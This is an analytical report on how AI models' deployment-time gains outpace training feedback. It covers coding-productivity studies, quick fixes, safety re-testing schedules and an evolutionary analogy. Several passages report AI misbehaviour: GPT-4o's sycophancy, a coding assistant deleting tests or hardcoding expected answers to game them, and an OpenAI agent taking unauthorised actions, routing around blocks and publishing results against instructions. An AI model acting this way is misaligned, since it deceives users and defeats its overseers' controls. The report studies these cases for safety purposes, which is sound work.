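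A further analysis covered people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch. Because they all started at about the same time, later changes in their output could be compared with the release dates of new models. Among early users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on *commits* (saved batches of changes to code) fell and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the leading Claude models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 replaced them. Newcomers can't explain this pattern, since the group stayed the same.

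GitHub Copilot's autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, is a rare case where people used an unchanged model for months. As far as Demirer and colleagues know, the underlying model wasn't updated between mid-2022 and February 2023. Among developers who adopted it in the second half of 2022, commits were 61% higher than expected in the first ten weeks, 40% higher in the next ten and 36% higher in the ten after that. The gain shrank over time, so if developers were learning to get more out of autocomplete, it didn't show up in their number of commits.

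However, users have less to learn with autocomplete than with an agent, because they don't have to divide a project into tasks, connect a test runner or decide which actions need approval. The Claude Code result is more relevant to agents, but it depends heavily on what happened after one release, and the software around the model was changing too. It is still better evidence about the role of new models than the company study, where the two explanations couldn't be separated. Practice with fixed weights probably accounts for the smaller part of the growth in individual programmers' output.

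These effects may also look larger than they are because people often adopt a tool just before a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its long-run effect was 23%, compared with 109% for AI agents that work alongside a developer, so this bias seems too small to explain the results. The data also cover only public projects, which leaves out most company software.

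### Where the extra work piles up

The best-known figure from the GitHub study is a 180% increase in commits, but no group of developers was measured before and after adopting everything. The figure adds together separate estimates for three kinds of tool:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
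| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Published software versions | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The increase shrinks from more than 1,600% for lines of code to 30% for published versions. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25.

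A simplified example with one stage shows how restrictive that is. Suppose finished output Y depends equally on the amount of code A and the amount of human review H, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code while review stays the same, output rises by about 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. After the first doubling, almost all gains in output have to come from changing the review.

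The company in the other study did change how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to automated review, much as the hypothetical coding team had its assistant read every change first. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

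He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many fixes. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify a year later. Changes that received a proper human review still took longer than they had before the surge. The company sped up mainly by sending fewer changes through that review.

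Human review hasn't declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents, the rate fell below 30%.

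More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. Producing software faster hasn't yet led to a matching increase in its use, perhaps because the extra apps are poor or because people need longer to find them.

### Electric motors and slow reorganisation

Companies had similar trouble benefiting from electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the slow effect of computers on productivity with the electrification of factories. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

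The reason was how people had built their factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with machines stacked on several floors around it and belts driving them all at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. In David's account, electrification did little for American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, adds that such a technology can even seem to lower productivity at first, because people spend effort on learning and reorganising that doesn't yet produce anything to sell.

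Old code may similarly limit how much software companies gain from AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by about 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age itself may not be the main reason for the difference.

In humans, culture changed first and genes took many generations to follow. The order may be reversed for organisations that use AI. The company took ten months to double its output, and Anthropic released seven models in that time. Developers can now release new weights faster than their customers can reorganise around the old ones. If all training stopped tomorrow, companies might still spend a year or more finding better ways to use their existing models.

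This comparison is not quite fair, because it sets the ten months a whole reorganisation took to show its effect against a single release. A company can take just an afternoon to change its rule about who approves code. Electrification also had to wait for owners to replace expensive buildings, which a software company doesn't have to do. The reversal is most plausible for changes that require many people to learn new jobs, and much less plausible for an instruction file or a playbook, which can improve within hours.

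Slow reorganisation should in principle give AI developers time to train models for the new ways of working but, as with the hypothetical coding team, a new way of reviewing code leaves few traces in the sessions they could train on. The gain at the company with the doubling target could therefore remain unaffected by training through several releases, even though each release came sooner than the next stage of the reorganisation.

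### Agents that share information

Agents can share information on a large scale within days, much faster than a company can retrain its staff. METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do, investigated OpenAI's evaluation incident in July, concentrating on the week from the 7th to the 13th. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the incident, an average of nearly 60 per agent.

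The July figures are evidence that agents running in the same week exchanged messages rapidly, but they don't show whether later agents inherited anything those agents learned. A discovery would outlast the agents' sessions only if a later agent could read a stored copy or if OpenAI trained a later model on the records.

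## Corrections and re-tests that do not wait for retraining

When a deployed model misbehaves, its developer can often respond within hours or days by rewording the model's instructions, filtering its inputs and outputs, removing a tool, restricting who may use the model, or restoring the previous weights. These measures don't shorten the feedback latency, but a company whose feedback takes four months to reach its weights may still be able to stop a particular fault within a day.

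### What each quick change can reach

Suppose again that a coding assistant sometimes deletes a failing test. The quickest remedy is to add a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A line such as "Never delete a test without asking" takes effect in the next session and would probably prevent most deletions. But the model may not always follow it, and its effect can fade. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long stretches of work until OpenAI trained a model specifically to remember them better.

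A *classifier* is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and can block it. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include classifiers that score an answer while the model is writing it and slower ones that examine it afterwards. If someone found a new *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, Anthropic planned to retrain the classifiers rapidly, and to adjust the model's prompt if a patch wasn't ready. Retraining a classifier doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the answers, so that model can still produce the harmful answer if someone asks in a way the classifier doesn't recognise.

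Tool permissions restrict an assistant's actions without changing the tendencies it learned in training. If the harness blocks changes to the test folder, the assistant can't delete a test from it, however it interprets its instructions. But if training has rewarded it for getting past failing tests, it might instead write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

Restricting access is a blunter correction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed interim steps for a model that needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready, such as blocking its responses or switching to a less capable model in one subject area. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one. Withdrawal stops good uses along with bad ones. It also leaves customers' notes, tools and working habits intact, so most of the deployment-time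 gain would return when access was restored.

Prompts, classifiers, permissions and access limits can correct a model's behavior without changing its dispositions, much as glasses correct poor sight without changing the genes behind it. Restoring earlier weights does change the model's dispositions, but only back to earlier ones. This removes faults the latest update introduced, but not faults both versions share, and it also discards the update's improvements.

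Developers depend on these measures most when no new weights are coming. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Quick changes may therefore matter more for the models already in use.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually exact timetable for one correction. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

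OpenAI had some warning. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process had no test for it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a trial liked it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

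| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

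OpenAI doesn't say when the first complaint came, but some users must have noticed the problem within three days, because their feedback was among the signals it watched that weekend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the reports as widespread by the time of the rollback. OpenAI introduced the new prompt about two days after the update had reached everyone, and finished restoring the old weights about two days after that. It credits the prompt with reducing much of the harm, but still went ahead with the full rollback.

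The rollback did not fix the way OpenAI had trained the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal open to the same kind of trouble that Cursor later had with its rewards. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Another update trained the same way could have brought the fault back, so OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback, add sycophancy tests and treat bad behaviour of this kind as a reason to block a release. On 2 May ChatGPT was still running the older version, so the feedback latency had not yet ended, although the visible problem had lasted less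 than a week.

OpenAI's testing had also not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. Flattery does more damage in deeply personal advice than in a recipe, and the company wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now asked for such advice, which it had seen less of a year before.

This fault was easy to correct quickly because it showed up in ordinary conversation, in a product that 500 million people used each week, and arrived with a single update whose predecessor was ready to go back into service. A fault that appears four months after a release, when customers connect the model to a new kind of tool, would be harder to correct. The previous weights might behave just as badly with that tool, so there may be no safe version to restore. Rollback therefore works much better for faults that come from retraining than for faults that come from what people build around the model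 afterwards, which are the kind an unshaped gain could bring.

### Withdrawing a long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described a harder case, in a model built to work unattended for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unauthorised actions in ways that existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to it. Controls on single actions were a poor defence because the model sometimes looked for another way to the same end when one was blocked, and because each step could look harmless even when the whole sequence was not.

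OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. To check the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

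Access stopped quickly, but the repair included retraining, so the pause mainly gave time for slower work. OpenAI gives no dates for the pause or the return, so the length of the pause is unknown. The replay also doesn't show how much of the later good behaviour came from the extra training and how much from users knowing when to step in. The difference matters because a monitor has to keep working for as long as the tendency remains.

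The pause also could not undo what the model had already done. In one incident, it had published a method for training a small language model in fewer steps on the public page of a project where people compete to do this, despite instructions to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. One entry came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which read the post during an evaluation by another company, built on the method and credited the source.

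In this case a discovery passed from one company's model to another's through a stored copy, with no training in between. The discovery was harmless, but a harmful one could have spread the same way, even if the model that made it had been withdrawn.

### How long a test result lasts

Before release, developers test whether a model has dangerous abilities. The result depends on both the model and the prompts, tools and number of attempts the testers gave it. The setup around the model can improve within hours, as the ACE playbook did, while the weights stay the same. A developer that schedules a second test of an unchanged model acknowledges that the first result can go out of date.

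The original version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for a new evaluation every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. Some of the rushed tests left out step-by-step reasoning, or generating many answers and keeping the best, although both techniques were already well known, so their results were behind the state of the art when they came out.

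Anthropic said the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team qualified this in a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that the tests had drawn out significantly less than the models could do, but that this was unlikely to have changed the outcome because the models were far enough below the danger thresholds.

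Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment once a model became "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that scheme with regular Risk Reports on all the company's deployed models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps these reports.

| Version | What triggers a new assessment | What the clock runs on |
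|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | Performance on tests, converted into training compute |
| 2.2 | "Six months’ worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated" | Calendar time |
| 3.4 | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Calendar time |
| 3.4 | Public release of a model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed | Judged capability |
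| 3.4 | "Within 30 days" of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Judged risk, then calendar time |

*Effective Compute* is close to the compute-equivalent gain and, despite its name, can rise through better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic wanted to count later improvements, such as better prompts and harnesses, in the same way. It explained that it measured these in calendar time because "we do not yet have a metric" that could estimate their effect more precisely.

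The two triggers in version 2.2 may have been roughly equivalent. Lifland and colleagues guessed at tenfold growth per year, which is about 3.2-fold over six months (the square root of ten), a little below the fourfold trigger. Their lower and higher assumptions give about 2 and 6.3. For techniques that need no fine-tuning, the rate worked out earlier gives only about 1.5 over six months. If these guesses are roughly right, six months was a reasonable interval for an average task, but it would be much too long for a task where one new harness produced most of the improvement.

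Version 2.2 also made some allowance for models improving between tests. A model passed only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use, and Anthropic was to forecast informally how much scores might rise before the next round. The policy promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. One critic wanted a firm commitment to test at least that often, but the Anthropic employee who replied did not understand the objection.

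Version 3.4 is firmer on timing because it sets a deadline for each Risk Report, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Its changelog lists no change to the three-to-six-month interval since version 3.0. But the policy no longer has a trigger for accumulated enhancements, so a much better harness for an existing model would ordinarily not be assessed until the next report, unless Anthropic chose to act sooner. Each report must give evaluation results for every model it covers, but it can reuse old results because the policy sets no maximum age for them.

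Since July, a report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next one takes the full six months, readers could be relying on information that is about seven months old. Anthropic wants the reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model and to remain applicable for several months. As in 2024, it is accepting lower frequency in exchange for higher quality.

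Capability-based triggers avoid a fixed wait, but someone has to notice when a model has gained the capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which is close to the worry behind the sharp left turn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that these models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

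That threshold is hard to test because it concerns a rate. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The earlier pace has to be calculated from at least three generations of models, and a doubling takes time to confirm, so waiting for observations could mean learning about the acceleration well after it began. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, but called that judgment uncertain.

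Forecasting lets a company act before a slow measurement is complete, but it makes the trigger depend heavily on the company's judgement. Anthropic has admitted that it did not always spot significant accelerations immediately and might miss one again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. A calendar deadline is crude, but it doesn't depend on spotting an acceleration. It seems sensible to use both forecasts and deadlines, and to add a trigger for major changes to the harness, which a developer can at least see in its own products.

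### Copies that nobody can recall

The quick corrections all work only if the developer runs the model or controls the service through which people reach it. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. Whoever runs the copy writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and decides whether to have a classifier. The developer can publish better weights the next day, but it can't make anyone install them. After the GPT-4o episode, a commentator quoted by Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back an open model.

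Many users would still have fixed the problem themselves. Those who disliked the flattery could have gone back to the older weights, and someone might have published a corrected version before the developer did. Voluntary correction works fairly well when the person running the model suffers from the fault, but it fails when that person wants the behaviour the developer is trying to remove or never hears about the problem. The fix never reaches such a copy, even if the developer's feedback latency, measured to the next public release, is only a few weeks.

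The copy can meanwhile become more capable. Its owner can add new tools and harnesses as they appear. Anyone with the copy, the skill and the computing power can also fine-tune it, using techniques that don't count as deployment-time gains for an ordinary customer. Lifland and colleagues argue that any assessment of the risks of publishing weights, or of their theft, should therefore allow for later enhancements. Even a year or two of growth at their estimated rate would make the original test a poor description of what people could do with the copy.

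Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Anthropic noted in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights to pass the required misuse tests, because users could probably train the safeguards away. The policy also allowed some margin in its capability tests in case someone stole a model in the following months and improved it.

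Re-testing an open model is still useful. Outsiders can do it without the developer's permission, and a worrying result can warn those who would have to defend against misuse, or persuade the developer not to publish its next model. But if a closed model fails a re-test, its developer can remove a tool or take the model offline the same day. With an open model, the developer has to leave enough safety margin before release to allow for harnesses and fine-tuning methods that nobody has invented yet.

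## Calculating the lag

The lag between deployment and training depends on both the release interval and the feedback latency, and simple arithmetic can show which matters more. The model used here is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and some of its inputs are guesses.

### How old the evidence gets

Suppose a developer releases new weights every T weeks, and each release is trained on everything that happened in deployment until L weeks before the release. An event just before that cutoff has a feedback latency of L weeks. An event just after it has to wait for the next release, so its latency is L + T weeks.

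On release day, the newest evidence behind the weights is L weeks old. It gets a week older every week until it is L + T weeks old, when the next release brings the age back down to L. On average, therefore:

average lag = L + T/2

Engineers use the same reasoning for devices that send status reports over a network. *The Age of Information* (2016) describes how the age of the latest report rises steadily until a new one arrives, then drops to the age of the new report, tracing a sawtooth on a graph. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) distinguishes the average age from the peak age, which here are L + T/2 and L + T.

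If the release interval is 8 weeks, close to the recent gaps between OpenAI's leading general models, and the feedback latency is 12 weeks, the lag runs from 12 to 20 weeks and averages 16. The 12-week latency is an assumption, since the real figure isn't public.

Halving the release interval to 4 weeks would give a lag of 12 to 16 weeks, with an average of 14, saving only 2 weeks. Halving the feedback latency to 6 weeks would save 6 weeks. Even a developer that released new weights every hour would remain 12 weeks behind if each release relied on evidence that was 12 weeks old. Cursor's five-hour cycle reduces the lag so much because it shortens both the release interval and the feedback latency.

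Unevenly spaced releases lengthen the average lag. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 14 weeks, their mean is still 8 weeks, but the average lag rises from 16 weeks to just over 18, because users spend seven eighths of their time in the long gaps. A burst of releases after a pause therefore reduces the average lag less than the same number of evenly spaced releases would.

The formula also assumes that each release responds to everything before its cutoff, so it underestimates how long a fault will last if the developer overlooks or postpones it.

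### From weeks to unshaped gain

Converting the lag into an amount of unshaped gain requires a speed. If deployment-time gains grow at a steady r orders of magnitude of compute-equivalent gain a year, then:

unshaped gain = 10^(r × lag in years)

Lifland and colleagues' central estimate was a factor of ten a year. At that rate, the average lag of 16 weeks gives an unshaped gain of about 2.0, equivalent to roughly doubling training compute, and the peak lag of 20 weeks gives 2.4.

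The evidence for that rate is weak, and it includes techniques that involve fine-tuning. The earlier estimate for techniques that leave the weights unchanged was about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which gives an average of 1.3 and a peak of 1.4. The next table keeps the release interval at 8 weeks and varies the two least certain inputs.

| Assumed feedback latency | Average lag | Unshaped gain at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | Unshaped gain at 1 order of magnitude a year |
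|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 weeks | 16 weeks | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 26 weeks | 30 weeks | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 52 weeks | 56 weeks | 2.7 | 12 |

Slow improvement with year-old feedback leaves more gain that feedback hasn't shaped than fast improvement with 12-week-old feedback. Calculating the lag therefore requires the age of the feedback as well as better measurements of how quickly harnesses improve, and developers don't publish the records that would show that age.

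### Gains that level off and gains that compound

The rate of gain may not be steady. Let g(t) be the total gain, in orders of magnitude, t weeks after a major release. If later updates can use the same prompts and tools, and the lag stays at its average of 16 weeks, the unshaped gain is g(t) − g(t − 16), or g(t) during the first 16 weeks.

Three made-up curves give very different results:

- **Steady:** the gain grows by one order of magnitude a year, so g(t) = t/52.
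- **Levelling off:** people find half of the remaining improvement every two weeks, and the total approaches a factor of 2. This gives g(t) = 0.30 × (1 − 2^(−t/2)).
- **Compounding:** each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The gain starts at half an order of magnitude a year, and its speed doubles every 26 weeks, so g(t) = 0.36 × (2^(t/26) − 1).

The table converts the results back into factors, so 1.0 means that no unshaped gain is left.

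| Curve | Starting speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Unshaped gain after 4 weeks | After 16 weeks | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Levelling off | 5.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compounding | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 100 |

The curve that levels off starts almost 11 times as fast as the compounding one and has the largest unshaped gain of the three after a month. By the end of the year, training has caught up with it completely, and the compounding curve has the largest unshaped gain. The ranking of the three curves after one month is the reverse of their ranking at the end of the year.

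The hundredfold figure is not a forecast, and Lifland and colleagues expected returns on any one model to diminish. They explained that such limits are hard to see in published results because researchers keep moving to larger models and developing techniques for them, so few people keep improving an old model until the gains run out. New weights may also raise the limit, which could let gains compound across several releases even if they level off on each one.

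The clearest evidence of levelling off comes from the ACE playbook, which added little after the first pass through its training tasks. But that was one method on one set of tasks, and people keep finding new methods. If they found one every 16 weeks, and each levelled off at a twofold gain, the total would still grow steadily, by about one order of magnitude a year.

The shape of the curve affects how much of a model's later improvement testers can find before release. Suppose they improve a new model's prompts and tools as quickly as customers later would. If gains level off as in the example, the testers will find half of the eventual gain in two weeks and 88% in six. The developer can then train the model in response, or at least judge its safety at close to its full ability. In the same six weeks, testers would find only 12% of the first year's gain on the steady curve and 6% on the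 compounding curve.

Testing also adds to the lag. If it delays a release by six extra weeks, the average lag grows from 16 weeks to 22, and the unshaped gain on the steady curve rises from 2.0 to 2.6. Long testing may still be worth it, because it can catch dangerous faults unrelated to later improvements. But it works well as a way of keeping up with deployment only if most of the gain comes early.

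Real testers might find improvements faster or slower than customers do. A playbook like ACE's takes only hours to build, so a developer could run many searches before a release. But customers bring tasks and tools that the developer never thought of, and searching on the developer's own tasks won't reveal what customers do with those.

### How far genes trail a moving target

Biologists have a standard model of a population adapting to a changing environment. Lynch and Lande analysed it in 1993, and *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews later work on it. Suppose springs are getting warmer and caterpillars are appearing earlier, so the best date for a bird to lay its eggs also gets earlier. Birds that lay close to the best date raise more young. Their offspring inherit some of the tendency to lay early, so the population's average laying date gets earlier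 too.

The model needs three numbers:

- k is how far the *optimum*, the best value of the trait, moves in each generation.
- G is the genetic variance, the part of the variation between individuals that offspring can inherit.
- V is the width of selection. A large V means that individuals far from the optimum do only slightly worse than those close to it.

It is convenient to measure the trait in *phenotypic standard deviations*, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between individuals. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, show that the population closes a fixed share of the gap in each generation:

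s = G / (G + V)

When the optimum starts to move, the gap is small and so is the response, so the population falls behind. As the gap widens, the response grows, until the population moves by k in each generation, just as the optimum does. From then on s × lag = k, which gives:

lag = k/s = k(G + V)/G

When V is much larger than G, the lag is close to kV/G, a formula that *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* credits to Lynch and Lande. With k = 0.01, V = 20 and G = 0.5, the lag is 0.4 standard deviations (0.41 without the approximation). It takes about 28 generations to reach half its final size.

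Dividing the lag by k gives the population's delay in generations, which is V/G, or 40, however fast the optimum moves. For humans, at 20 years per generation, that would be 800 years. The delay in the model of AI training is 16 weeks, and it also doesn't depend on how fast the deployed system improves. In both models, the gap is the speed of change multiplied by the delay.

### Why a population can fall too far behind

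A wider gap makes a population evolve faster, but only because more of its members die or fail to breed. In this model, the survival rate relative to a population at the optimum is about exp(−lag²/2V). The next table keeps V = 20 and G = 0.5, and assumes each individual has two offspring, or four per couple.

| Movement of the optimum per generation (k) | Steady lag, in standard deviations | Survival relative to a population at the optimum | Surviving offspring per individual |
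|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 99.6% | 1.99 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 90% | 1.81 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 67% | 1.34 |
| 0.13 | 5.2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 20% | 0.40 |

Slow change costs almost nothing. At about 0.13 standard deviations per generation, each individual leaves just one survivor to replace it. Beyond that, the gap needed to make the population evolve fast enough is so wide that the population shrinks before it gets there. If each individual has b offspring, the critical rate is approximately:

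critical k = G × √(2 ln b / V)

As a population shrinks, it also loses genetic variation, which lowers G, slows its response and widens the gap further. But Kopp and Matuszewski point out that a shortage of variation usually doesn't start the decline. The population dies out because even its best-adapted members are now far from the optimum. A shrinking population may still catch up and recover after a single sudden change, but not if the optimum keeps moving.

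The danger can be hard to see from the population's size. If the optimum moves by 0.2 standard deviations per generation, enough offspring survive to maintain the example population's numbers for about 44 generations. Bürger and Krall note that the decline afterward is usually much shorter than this stage.

Weaker selection lowers the critical rate in this model. If V is 200 instead of 20, the rate falls from 0.13 to about 0.04, because being slightly out of date reduces fitness so little that the population falls far behind the optimum before selection is strong enough to keep it from falling further. Very strong selection is also dangerous, because it kills many individuals even when the optimum stays still. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* describes this trade-off, in which stronger selection raises mortality but lets a population tolerate faster change.

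Kopp and Matuszewski suggest a rule of thumb that populations can rarely sustain more than about 0.1 standard deviations of genetic change per generation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) give a newer, lower estimate in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated almost 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with genetic characteristics based largely on studies of natural populations. Only about 5% survived 240,000 generations of steady change. From these survivors and theory, they concluded that most species can sustain no more than 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation.

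The simulations left out some things that could help real populations, such as *plasticity*, the ability of individuals to adjust during their lives. Great tits in one 60-year study have been laying eggs earlier by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or about 0.04 per generation, which is at the top of that range. The biologists who ran the study think plasticity can account for the change so far. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that plasticity slows the change that genes have to match. If individual birds adjusted for three quarters of the shift in the best laying date, k would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, and the lag in the worked example would fall from 1.6 to 0.4. Culture can also slow the change that human genes have to match.

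Biologists can also estimate the lag in wild populations without knowing where the optimum is. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* calculates it from the strength of current selection on a trait and the range of trait values over which fitness stays high, then compares it with the largest lag at which a population could still replace itself. AI developers have no equivalent measure, because users' reactions to a model don't reliably show how much of its behaviour training still has to correct.

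### Small steps and large jumps

Suppose the optimum jumps by one standard deviation and then stays put. The population in the worked example closes about 2.4% of the remaining gap in each generation, so its steps keep getting smaller and it needs 28 generations to get halfway. The developer in the AI example, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged for 12 to 20 weeks after a new problem appears, then may fix all of it in a single release.

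Natural selection acts on any inherited difference that affects how many offspring survive, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and on average it moves the trait towards the optimum. A developer, by contrast, chooses which behaviour to train and how strongly to reward it. The developer can make a large correction to a fault that affects few users, but can also miss a common fault or make a large change in the wrong direction, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

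Developers also have more control over the delay. They can shorten L by collecting feedback sooner or testing more quickly, whereas a population can't decide to have more genetic variation. (Its variation can increase while the optimum moves. Kopp and Matuszewski cite simulations in which it grew up to fourfold, but only in large populations.)

The simple AI model has no critical rate, because it assumes a developer needs no more time to respond to a large change than to a small one. If deployment-time gains grew by ten orders of magnitude a year, the average unshaped gain would be a factor of about 1,200, but the average lag would still be 16 weeks.

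Suppose instead that each order of magnitude of unshaped gain adds 26 weeks to the feedback latency, because the developer has more unfamiliar behaviour to understand and test. At one order of magnitude a year, the average lag then settles at 32 weeks instead of 16, and the average unshaped gain rises from 2.0 to about 4. At two orders of magnitude a year, the lag keeps growing, because each extra week of delay adds enough unshaped gain to cause another week of delay. Nobody has measured whether feedback latency grows like this. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are consistent with it, since the company delayed training after its agents behaved in ways it had not prepared for.

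## Whether the developers' lag resembles the genetic one

In the models of both genes and AI training, the gap equals the speed of change multiplied by the delay. That likeness is thin, because the same sum gives the distance between a late train and its timetable. To support a prediction about AI, the two cases would also have to share whatever let human abilities get so far from anything natural selection had shaped. Written out as an argument, the human story has four premises:

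1. A faster process of improvement runs inside a slower one.
2. The products of the faster process persist without passing through the slower one.
3. The slower process can't intervene in the meantime.
4. When the slower process does respond, its response is small beside what has accumulated.

If all four are true, capabilities drift beyond what the slower process shaped. Whether that drift does harm depends on what the capabilities are used for.

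### The argument applied to humans

Culture depends on brains that genes built, and it changes faster than genes do, though how much faster depends on the measure. Speed alone can't explain why humans drifted away from reproduction. Every animal with a brain learns much faster than its genes change, yet Kulveit points out that other species' brains have stayed mostly in line with reproduction. A crow can learn a great deal and still spend its life feeding, avoiding predators and raising young. Humans differ from other animals in that more of what they learn outlives them and becomes the basis for further learning, so the persistence of learning seems to matter more than its speed.

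Pope notes that evolution doesn't intervene when an animal learns something that will reduce its number of offspring. Mowshowitz objects, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that reproduction continuously limits culture. Monastic communities, for example, stayed small because their members had few children. He thinks this control worked better when culture changed slowly. Selection can eventually make a way of life rarer if its followers have few descendants, but a new habit can spread across a continent before that happens.

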